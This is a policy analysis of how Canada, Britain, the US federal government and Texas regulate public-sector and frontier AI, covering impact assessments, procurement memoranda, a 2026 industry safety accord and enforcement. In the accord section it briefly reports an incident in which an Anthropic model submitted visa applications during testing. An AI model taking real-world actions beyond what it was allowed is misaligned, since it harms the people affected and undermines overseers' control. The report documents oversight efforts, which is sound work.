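| Approval needed | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

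At every level, departments must test for bias before launch, monitor results, consult their lawyers and tell people how they can challenge a decision. A department that uses proprietary software must also keep the right to examine and test it, which is one way the directive can affect a supplier.

The largest change comes between Levels II and III, because from Level III a human must make the final decision. The 15% deduction can move a system from Level III down to Level II. A project with a raw score of 93 out of 169, or 55%, would be at Level III. With enough safeguards, its score would fall to about 79, or 47%, and the department could then automate the final decision. The deduction would let the department drop one of the most important safeguards in return for having others, although there is a case for rewarding good safeguards.

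Another weakness of the questionnaire is that the Treasury Board tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. A department that has not checked how its system affects people could therefore get a lower score than one that has checked and found a problem. Outside experts could catch this at Level II and above, but Level I systems need no outside review.

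### A worked example: sorting work permit applications

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses two tools to sort work permit applications from people already in the country. The tools identify routine applications and can find those applicants eligible. They send complex applications to officers for ordinary processing. They cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and an officer makes the final decision on every application. Both tools use rules that staff wrote, without machine learning. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives the points for each answer in the tools' assessment.

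The department's answers totalled 52 points. The maximums in the right-hand column are from a 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. That version had fewer questions than the current one and is probably the closest match.

| Area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | 27 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 7 |
| Impact | 20 | 42 |
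| Data | 22 | 44 |
| **Total** | **52** | **126** |

The project points came from three answers: the decisions have very high stakes (4 points), the area is under intense public scrutiny (3), and the service would be slow without the tools (2). Using personal information added 4 points, as did drawing on several sources of data and connecting to other computer systems. The algorithm added no points because the department considered the process easy to explain and not a trade secret. The department still keeps the rules from the public to protect the integrity of the immigration system.

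With those maximums, 52 points is 41%, which is within Level II. The department earned 35 of the 46 points available for safeguards, two fewer than it needed for the deduction. The deduction would have lowered the score to about 44 points, or 35%, without changing the level.

By comparison, an employment insurance tool scored 30 points and was rated Level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. That score would be 24% on the same scale, just below the boundary with Level II. The department that runs the tool did not need an outside review or a public notice.

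The immigration department also judged that its tools would have "little to no impact" on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests. Each of these answers added one point. The department reasoned that the tools only approve eligibility, so they cause no harm themselves. This is partly convincing, since a person cannot lose a permit because of an automated refusal. But sorting affects how quickly people get an answer, and applicants whom the tools do not clear may wait longer.

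### How applicants experience a similar system

The department uses a different system for visitor visas and extended it in January 2022 to all applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). This system does use machine learning, specifically a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. It too is at Level II and leaves refusals to officers.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the official documents on this system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The documents describe some real safeguards. Officers do not see the sorting rules or the system's analysis, which should make them less likely to defer to it. Reviewers at the National Research Council suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

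The explanations seem to have been of little use to applicants. The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums and grouped them by subject. About 5% were specifically about visitor visas. In these, people compared cases to work out why officers had refused them, how much money they needed to show and how long they would wait. One post described a traveller who reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour layover but was refused for insufficient funds.

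These posts are weak evidence about the algorithm. People who have been refused are more likely to post, and officers made those refusals. Applicants also can't tell whether the sorting made any difference. That is a problem for the directive too, since one of its aims is to let people understand and challenge decisions in which software played a part. A published assessment of a whole system does little to help an applicant find out what happened to their own application.

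### Compliance with the directive

If a department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board can take any measure it considers appropriate within the limits of the Financial Administration Act. The consequences fall on institutions and individual officials. The directive sets no fines and creates no independent regulator. An applicant can ask the Federal Court to review a refusal, but the court would review the decision, not whether the department had filled in a questionnaire properly.

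Public evidence on compliance is limited and comes largely from the departments themselves. When a member of parliament asked in 2023 about assessments and breaches, the immigration department (IRCC) replied that it had published seven assessments, more than any other federal body. All seven were at Level II. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), which reproduces the reply, adds that nobody had found the department or its staff in breach, and that it had received a perfect score on the directive in a government management review. The Immigration and Refugee Board, a separate tribunal, had completed no assessments.

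A clean record of this kind depends on which tools a department thinks it must assess. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists several sorting tools, including one for study permits, as not needing an assessment because they do not make or recommend a decision about a client. The government's guide excludes sorting by criteria set in legislation, such as the applicant's age, but says a system may be covered if its rules come from officials' experience and judgement. The study permit tool uses rules that officers developed, so excluding it is at least debatable.

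Canada's electronic travel authorisation system has no assessment because it predates the requirement's cut-off date, even though it is more automated than the work permit tools. It can approve some travellers without involving an officer.

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of federal AI systems, which gives a better idea of how many fall outside the directive. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems in 42 institutions and found that 86% were for internal use. Many of these would not need an assessment, so having fewer assessments than systems does not prove that departments are breaking the rules. The paper criticises the register for describing the technology in some detail but leaving out much of what officials do with it, including how far they can depart from its output and what training they receive. An entry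 also may not explain how to contest a system's results.

### The Canadian bill that would have bound companies

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. Unlike the directive, the act would have applied to companies that design, develop or supply AI systems in interprovincial or international trade, and would have exempted federal government institutions.

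A company responsible for a "high-impact" system would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, monitor its safeguards, keep records and publish a plain-language description. It would also have had to notify the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm. A company that broke these rules could have been fined up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. For the most serious offences, the maximum fine would have been 25 million dollars or 5% of revenue, and individuals could have gone to prison.

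The bill originally left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations. Companies could not tell whether the law would cover them, and civil society groups objected that parliament was being asked to approve a law without knowing its scope. Critics also disliked that the proposed supervisor, a commissioner, would sit inside the ministry responsible for promoting the AI industry. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for developers of general-purpose models. These amendments would have brought the bill closer to the EU's AI Act and made it explicitly relevant to frontier developers for the first time.

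The amendments came too late for the bill to pass. A House of Commons committee was still working on it on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the parliamentary session ended. In Canada, unfinished government bills die with the session unless the House agrees to revive them.

The remaining measures for companies were mostly voluntary. In September 2023 the government published a code of conduct for developers and managers of advanced generative AI, as a stopgap until the act could take effect. Companies that signed it promised to assess risks, test their systems before release and share information about them, but they face no legal penalty for breaking those promises. The government also set up a Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 to carry out research, but gave it no power over companies.

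Evan Solomon, whom Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed in May 2025 as Canada's first AI minister, said he would not bring the old bill back in full and wanted to put more weight on AI adoption and economic growth. He pointed to privacy law as the place for new protections and opened a consultation on a national AI strategy that autumn. A privacy law could restrict the personal data that a developer uses for training, but it would be an awkward way to make the developer test whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

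### Britain's transparency standard

In November 2021, the British government published the first version of its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools to the public. Each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer part with details such as who owns the tool, how officials use it in decisions, what data it relies on and what risks they have identified.

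Publishing was voluntary until February 2024, when ministers announced that it would become compulsory for central government departments. The requirement also covers arm's-length bodies (public agencies that work at some distance from ministers) if they provide public services or deal directly with the public. Local councils and police forces can use the standard voluntarily. Covered bodies must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. They can withhold information for reasons such as national security.

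Departments were slow to comply. In November 2024 the *Guardian* found only nine records on the public register, and none from a Whitehall department since the announcement that they would be compulsory. In January 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, counted 33 and criticised the lack of progress. A 2023 National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies had found that 37% were already using AI, often in more than one way. Some of those tools would not need a record, but 33 was clearly a small part of what the public might expect to see.

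One important missing record was for a machine learning system that the Department for Work and Pensions used to flag possible fraud in claims for advance payments of universal credit, a welfare benefit. The department's own analysis found that the system flagged people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned this in December 2024 through a freedom of information request rather than the register. The department argued that officials still made the final decision, which limits the harm, but there is still reason to publish a record.

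The British duty is government policy and has no statutory basis. A department that publishes late may face embarrassing questions in parliament, but it will not be fined. The standard is also narrower than Canada's directive. It requires departments to describe their tools, while the directive also requires outside review, human decisions and senior approval depending on the level of risk.

British data protection law binds private companies as well as public bodies, but its rules on automated decisions have recently loosened. It used to generally ban wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with narrow exceptions. Since 5 February 2026 it has allowed more of these decisions, subject to safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A bank that rejects loan applicants by computer therefore still has legal duties towards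 them, but these provisions impose none on a developer training a model that makes no decisions about anyone.

### Britain's promised law on frontier models

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After it won the election, the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the session, included a commitment to seek suitable legislation but did not name a bill. Ministers at first had a short bill in mind, but by mid-2025 they were discussing a broader one that might also cover copyright. This caused further delay, and no text had been published by the end of the year.

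The delay matters especially for the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. The institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. No statute gives it a right to examine models, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Late in 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

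Voluntary access let the institute begin work within months, and engineers may share more with testers who cannot fine their employer. But a developer can refuse access, grant it only days before release, or withhold a model that it uses internally. If the testers find a serious problem, they cannot order the company to fix it or delay the launch. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a general-purpose model and restrict its sale. Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, said in November 2024 that the planned law would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. Britain has one of the most experienced public testing teams in the world, but without that law the team cannot legally compel companies to cooperate.

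### Why the rules for departments came first

The simplest explanation is that both governments needed a statute to bind companies but not to instruct their own staff. Canada's Treasury Board issued its directive under powers it already had, and British ministers could make the transparency standard compulsory by announcing it.

Canada also had a legal reason to regulate government first. Public authorities there already owe people procedural fairness, which is roughly a fair hearing and a decision they can understand. Using software could make that duty harder to meet, and the directive sets out steps officials can follow to meet it. Companies training general-purpose models had no equally settled duty, so the drafters of the Canadian bill had to invent most of the rules and then defend them to industry.

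In Britain, economic and diplomatic worries probably mattered more. Ministers wanted AI companies to invest in the country and were reluctant to move far from the United States after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. These concerns do not apply to a rule that makes a ministry describe its own software. They also do not explain why departments were so slow to follow the rule, since no company or foreign government was stopping them.

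The bill on companies died when the Canadian parliamentary session ended in January 2025, but the directive stayed in force because the Treasury Board had issued it without parliament. The Treasury Board can also weaken the directive on its own, so a future cabinet could cut its requirements without a vote in the House of Commons.

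## United States federal rules for agencies and their suppliers

The United States government controls its own use of AI mainly through memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office that supervises federal agencies. In April 2025 the Trump administration issued two memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it, to replace the Biden administration's versions. Both bind agencies, and the second also affects the companies that sell to them. The main federal measures aimed at frontier developers themselves are voluntary.

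### Rules for agencies' own use

In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster but to apply seven minimum practices to "high-impact" uses. The memorandum covers executive departments and independent regulators. In a 2020 statute, Congress ordered OMB to issue such guidance, but OMB decides most of the content and can rewrite it without a vote.

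A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police, immigration risk assessments, decisions on benefits, and federal hiring.

Suppose the Social Security Administration buys a model that scores benefit claims for likely fraud. Fraud detection is on the list, so the agency must follow the minimum practices if the score is a principal basis for stopping a payment, even when an official approves each case.

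| Minimum practice | What the agency might do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Try the model on realistic claims and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the tool's purpose, data, costs and effects on civil rights, and have a colleague from outside the project review the record |
| Monitoring | Check regularly whether the model's errors are changing |
| Staff training | Teach caseworkers how to interpret a score |
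| Human oversight | Make a person accountable for how staff use the scores |
| Appeals | Offer claimants a timely human review, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let claimants and staff comment on the tool, where appropriate |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. An agency must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply.

The phrase "principal basis" gives agencies some room to avoid the rules. An official could argue that caseworkers treat the fraud score as one signal among many, and record in writing that the use is not high-impact. The agency's chief AI officer can overrule that decision, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

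The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Canadian tools that sort work permit applications use such rules, so the memorandum would not cover them, although Canada's directive does. But OMB does not exempt systems that learn from data just because they are simple.

According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the safeguards largely match those of the Biden administration, although the new list of high-impact uses leaves out some earlier entries. By contrast, President Trump's revocation of Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025 ended a duty on developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. This difference is some evidence that rules for the government's own use of AI attract less political conflict than rules for companies.

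### Pilots, waivers and national security

Agencies can skip the minimum practices in pilot programmes "of limited scale and duration". The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, and people should be able to opt out where possible. The memorandum does not say how many people a pilot may cover or how long it may last.

The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must review each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Brookings notes that the explicit duty to disclose waivers is new.

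A White House fact sheet quoted by the news site MeriTalk describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Their job is to speed up the adoption of AI, which gives them a reason to approve waivers. The public summaries partly make up for this, but only if journalists, auditors or members of Congress read them.

National security has a much wider exclusion. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, which include military command systems and computers built into weapons. The intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices. The Department of Defense must follow them for an ordinary hiring tool, but it does not have to list its AI uses publicly. Separate policies govern military and intelligence AI.

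An individual cannot sue an agency merely for breaking the memorandum, which states that it creates no rights for the public. A claimant who loses a benefit because of the fraud tool can still challenge the decision under other laws. OMB can press an agency to comply but cannot fine it.

### What agencies must put in their contracts

A second memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), sets the rules for buying AI. They apply to contracts from tenders issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that an agency extends after that date. The table shows the terms that matter most to a developer.

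| Contract term | Status | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| No use of non-public agency data or outputs to train commercial AI without the agency's consent | Required | Training, but only on that agency's data |
| Access and time for the agency to run its own tests | Required, unless the agency lets the seller do the testing | The finished product |
| A description of how the seller tests the system | Required | Disclosure of the seller's testing |
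| Information for the impact assessment of a high-impact use | Required where such a use is likely | Disclosure, including about training data |
| Performance standards for new versions | Encouraged | Updates to the product |
| Notice before adding new AI features | To be considered | Updates to the product |

Only the first of these terms restricts training directly. It bars a developer from training its next commercial model on tax records or benefit claims, but it does not limit the rest of the training data, the amount of computing power or the abilities the developer tries to create.

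The disclosure terms could influence training indirectly. The impact assessment must summarise the data behind a high-impact system, including its training data, so the agency needs some of this information from the seller. A developer that expects such requests may keep better records. But if a seller does not give the agency access to the model or its data, M-25-21 lets the agency test the system by querying it and examining the answers.

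Agencies that test a product must use their own data, which the seller cannot see. This is sensible because a seller that knew the test questions could prepare the model for them. To test the fraud tool, the benefits agency could run it on old claims whose outcomes it knows and compare the errors across groups of claimants. This would probably reveal a biased score, but it would not show whether the underlying model could help a hacker break into a power station, which the agency has little reason to check.

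The memorandum on buying AI does not cover common commercial products in which AI plays a minor part, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, or AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative. The rules would not normally apply to a consultant that uses a chatbot to draft a report for an agency, though the agency can require the consultant to disclose that use. The memorandum also excludes the intelligence agencies and national security systems.

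### The neutrality rules for language models

The Trump administration has gone further in trying to shape how models answer political questions. In July 2025 the president issued an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains that agencies must buy only large language models (the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. Under the order's two principles, models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into the models' answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

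OMB turned the order into contract rules in a third memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025. Agencies must require sellers to provide basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more detail, including about training. The order tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

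A developer can comply without retraining its model by writing a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) for the version it sells to the government. Under the order, disclosing the system prompt is one way to show compliance. But a developer may find it cheaper to change the model for all its customers than to maintain a separate version, in which case the government's terms would also affect private users.

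Under these terms, if an agency cancels a contract because the seller failed to correct a breach, the seller may have to pay the cost of removing the model. Deciding what counts as a breach is difficult because people disagree about which answers on abortion or immigration are neutral. To reduce the risk of a breach, a company might make its model avoid such subjects, which would make it less useful but no more accurate.

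The order shows that the federal government is willing to use its purchases to influence a model's behaviour. The government could attach other conditions in the same way, such as outside testing for dangerous abilities, but neither the order nor the April 2025 memoranda require such testing.

### How much leverage the government has as a customer

A developer is more likely to change how it trains its models for a customer that provides much of its income. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. The full $200 million, if paid in one year, would have been about 1.4% of that. Civilian agencies paid very little at first. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the government their chatbots for one dollar.

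These prices suggest that the companies wanted federal business for reasons other than immediate income. A government contract can reassure private customers, and government staff who get used to a product may want to keep it. The government can also influence a developer's other customers, because many large companies are federal contractors. But if federal revenue were the only consideration, a frontier developer could afford to refuse a condition that would make its next model much slower or more expensive to build.

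The law may limit such conditions as well. The president's power to set purchasing policy comes mainly from a 1949 statute meant to make federal purchasing economical and efficient. President Biden relied on it in 2021 to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and three federal appeals courts then found he had probably exceeded his authority. A condition that the seller limit its training of unrelated models would be easier to challenge than a condition that the fraud tool work reliably, which is clearly connected to the purchase.

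### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the most prominent conflict over contract terms began because the Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to lift these restrictions, and the next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

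Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

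The department had a reasonable argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. It could not easily plan missions that relied on a tool whose maker might object to them. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without human control, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. Like any seller, the company was also free to decline the work. The dispute was unusual because the government tried to punish the company in addition to cancelling the contract.

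In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for civilian agencies, took a similar step by proposing a standard clause that would let the government use AI products for any lawful purpose. Such a clause could override some of a developer's safety limits. The government can therefore use its buying power to weaken developers' safeguards as well as to strengthen them, depending on what the president's administration wants.

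### Voluntary testing before release

The government has asked frontier developers for early access to their models but has not required it. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a signing ceremony over concerns about a similar policy (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). The order lets companies give national security agencies access to their most capable hacking models for up to 30 days before release. Companies can decline, and the government cannot approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

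Two legal commentators criticised the order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that it created the basis for workable oversight but failed to make it mandatory. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed the normal rulemaking process. In September the administration had still not published the framework for these reviews, which supports Heath's concern. A company that wants federal contracts may feel it has to take part, while the public cannot see what officials ask for. A statute could address both criticisms by making the tests compulsory and letting courts review officials' decisions.

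### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

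1. Internal controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and prevent the model from breaking into other computer systems.
2. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
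4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three groups and make sure that the company acts on them.

The accord covers training, which the binding memoranda for agencies barely address. It could also apply to a model that a developer uses only internally, because the monitoring starts before release. If all six companies kept these promises well, the accord would do more about dangerous abilities than any federal purchasing rule has so far.

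At first the accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
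| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Made public a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum in-house standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, convened independent board members to check whether it is complying |

A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, because the auditor has no deadline to finish. The companies also set their own internal standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its standard even if that standard was too weak. In the last commitment, the companies only "aim" to hold a meeting.

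A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His administration could still embarrass a company publicly or stop buying from it. Such pressure may work on a company that needs the government's goodwill, but only if officials are willing to apply it.

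The task force has already taken a firmer tone over incidents. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its leaders. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord gives the task force no power to fine companies that fail to report incidents.

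### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce the FTC Act, a general consumer law, against AI companies. The Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

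In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, unlike an invitation from the task force. An investigation does not mean that either company broke the law.

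Consumer law could give some legal force to voluntary commitments. If a company told customers that an outside auditor had checked its safety controls when no auditor had, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC would have more difficulty acting against a company that made no such claim. It might call the company's testing practices unfair, but it would have to show harm to consumers, and a model used only inside the company may have no consumers.

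The sanctions also come late. For a first violation, the FTC usually seeks an order requiring the company to make specific changes, and it can obtain fines if the company breaks the order. This approach works better for a misleading advertisement than for a model that could cause irreversible harm the first time something goes wrong. The FTC also cannot require every developer to run a particular test just by investigating two of them.

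### Proposals for a binding federal law

Congress could impose duties on frontier developers directly. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers that refused could face fines of at least a million dollars a day. Congress has not passed the bill.

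Amodei proposed broader legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period would apply to internal deployment, which purchasing rules hardly affect.

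Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because the head of a leading developer proposed the rules, and fixed costs such as audits weigh more heavily on small companies. But a high computing threshold would exempt most of them, and the waiting period would mainly slow the companies that already have the strongest models, including Amodei's own.

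Another objection is that an American law would not bind developers in China, who could catch up while American companies waited for approval. The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A duty to test for dangerous abilities and report the results might delay a large developer by a few weeks, while a long ban on training could end its lead. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI, and that his vice president has praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them.

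A power to block training could also be abused. The Anthropic dispute shows how an administration can use its existing powers against a developer that resists its demands, and a licensing power could give it a stronger means of doing so. Congress could reduce the danger by defining the risks that justify a block and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. The accord mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense but sets no date for them. Several states have gone ahead with binding laws of their own.

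## United States state laws: Texas, California, New York and Illinois

The original Texas bill would have imposed many duties on private companies, but the final act puts most of its specific duties on government bodies. California, New York and Illinois instead passed laws for frontier developers. The Trump administration wants to displace many state AI laws, but its December 2025 plan would let states keep rules for their own purchases and use of AI.

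### The first Texas bill

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, introduced the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (*H.B. No. 1709*) in December 2024. The bill covered "high-risk" systems, those that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as housing, insurance, health care or essential government services. It exempted small businesses.

Suppose a large property company uses a program to rank people who apply to rent its apartments. The bill would have affected three parties:

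- The program's developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, give the landlord a written report on the program's limits and training data, and withdraw or recall the program if it broke the rules.
- The landlord would have had to assess the program's impact every year, tell applicants which factors it used, and notify the authorities and the people affected if it caused discrimination.
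- A rejected applicant could have asked for an explanation and, if the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, appealed.

The definition of "substantial factor" covered only a factor given more weight than any other, so a landlord who gave more weight to income than to the program's ranking might have avoided all of these duties.

The bill would have done little about the dangerous abilities of frontier models. Fortune (2025) reported that it mainly addressed discrimination, unlike the California bill on catastrophic risks that the state's governor had vetoed in September 2024. But one of its bans could have caused trouble for developers of general-purpose models. It would have prohibited any system "capable of producing" illegal sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, and many image generators can produce such material unless their developers prevent it.

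### How the Texas act shrank

Technology companies and free-market groups attacked the bill. Critics said it was too much like the EU's AI Act, according to Mondaq's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Cleaned Up Out of the House*. Capriglione filed a much shorter version, HB 149, in March 2025. The House passed it 146 to 3, Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares the first bill with the act as signed, using the text of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*.

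| Subject | First bill (HB 1709) | Final act (HB 149) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers, distributors and deployers must take reasonable care | Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Risk policies and impact assessments | Developers and deployers | No such duty |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Government agencies and health care providers |
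| Explanations and appeals | People whom a decision harms | No such right |
| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government bodies |
| Identifying people from biometric data or images gathered online | Banned for everyone | Banned for government bodies if they lack consent and infringe the person's rights |
| Manipulation | Banned if the aim or effect is to distort behaviour harmfully | Banned if the aim is to encourage self-harm, violence or crime |
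| Illegal sexual images | Banned if a system can produce them | Banned if producing or distributing them is the system's sole purpose |

Companies thus lost nearly all their duties to check what a system does, but are still subject to a short list of bans that depend on their intent. HB 149 would not cover a program like Amazon's hiring tool, which was unintentionally biased against women, because under the act an unequal effect on a protected group does not by itself prove intent. Older laws on employment and housing discrimination might still help people such a program rejects.

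The intent tests also largely exclude general-purpose models, because a model that can also write code and translate letters does not have the sole purpose of producing illegal images. A developer can defend itself by showing that someone else, such as a customer, used the model for the prohibited purpose. For HB 149's ban on chatbots that hold sexual conversations while imitating a child, however, the attorney general only has to show that the company acted intentionally.

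An older Texas law still covers companies' use of fingerprints, voiceprints and other biometric identifiers, but HB 149 exempts the training of AI models from it unless the purpose is to identify a specific person.

TCAI's *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* describes the revised bill as covering "mostly government-deployed AI". TCAI, which campaigns for AI regulation, blames the change on pressure from the technology lobby after President Trump took office. That explanation is partisan, but the description of the bill matches a law firm's summary. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* also describes fewer and much narrower obligations for companies, along with new conditions on government use.

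### The rules that Texas kept for government

HB 149 has exceptions for the public sector too. Its definition of a governmental entity leaves out public universities and hospital districts. A state agency also does not have to carry out a duty under the act in any year when the legislature has not funded that duty. An agency without funding could put off telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, but the ban on social scoring would still apply because the funding clause covers only duties to act.

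The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, a second act from the same session, contains the more detailed rules and took effect on 1 September 2025. It requires the state's information technology department to write a code of ethics and minimum standards for AI, which state agencies and local governments must adopt. Stricter rules apply to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which make or can change decisions about someone's access to a government service.

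If a state agency used the landlord's ranking program to decide who gets help with housing, the agency or its supplier would have to assess the risk of unlawful harm. The landlord has no such duty under either act. The assessment is confidential, so a family denied help could not read it.

SB 1964 also affects companies that sell to the state. If the attorney general finds that a supplier has broken the rules, the supplier gets two periods of about a month each to fix the violation before the agency can cancel the contract. If a supplier loses more than one contract this way, the state can bar it from further work for state agencies. A company that sells only to private landlords does not face these penalties.

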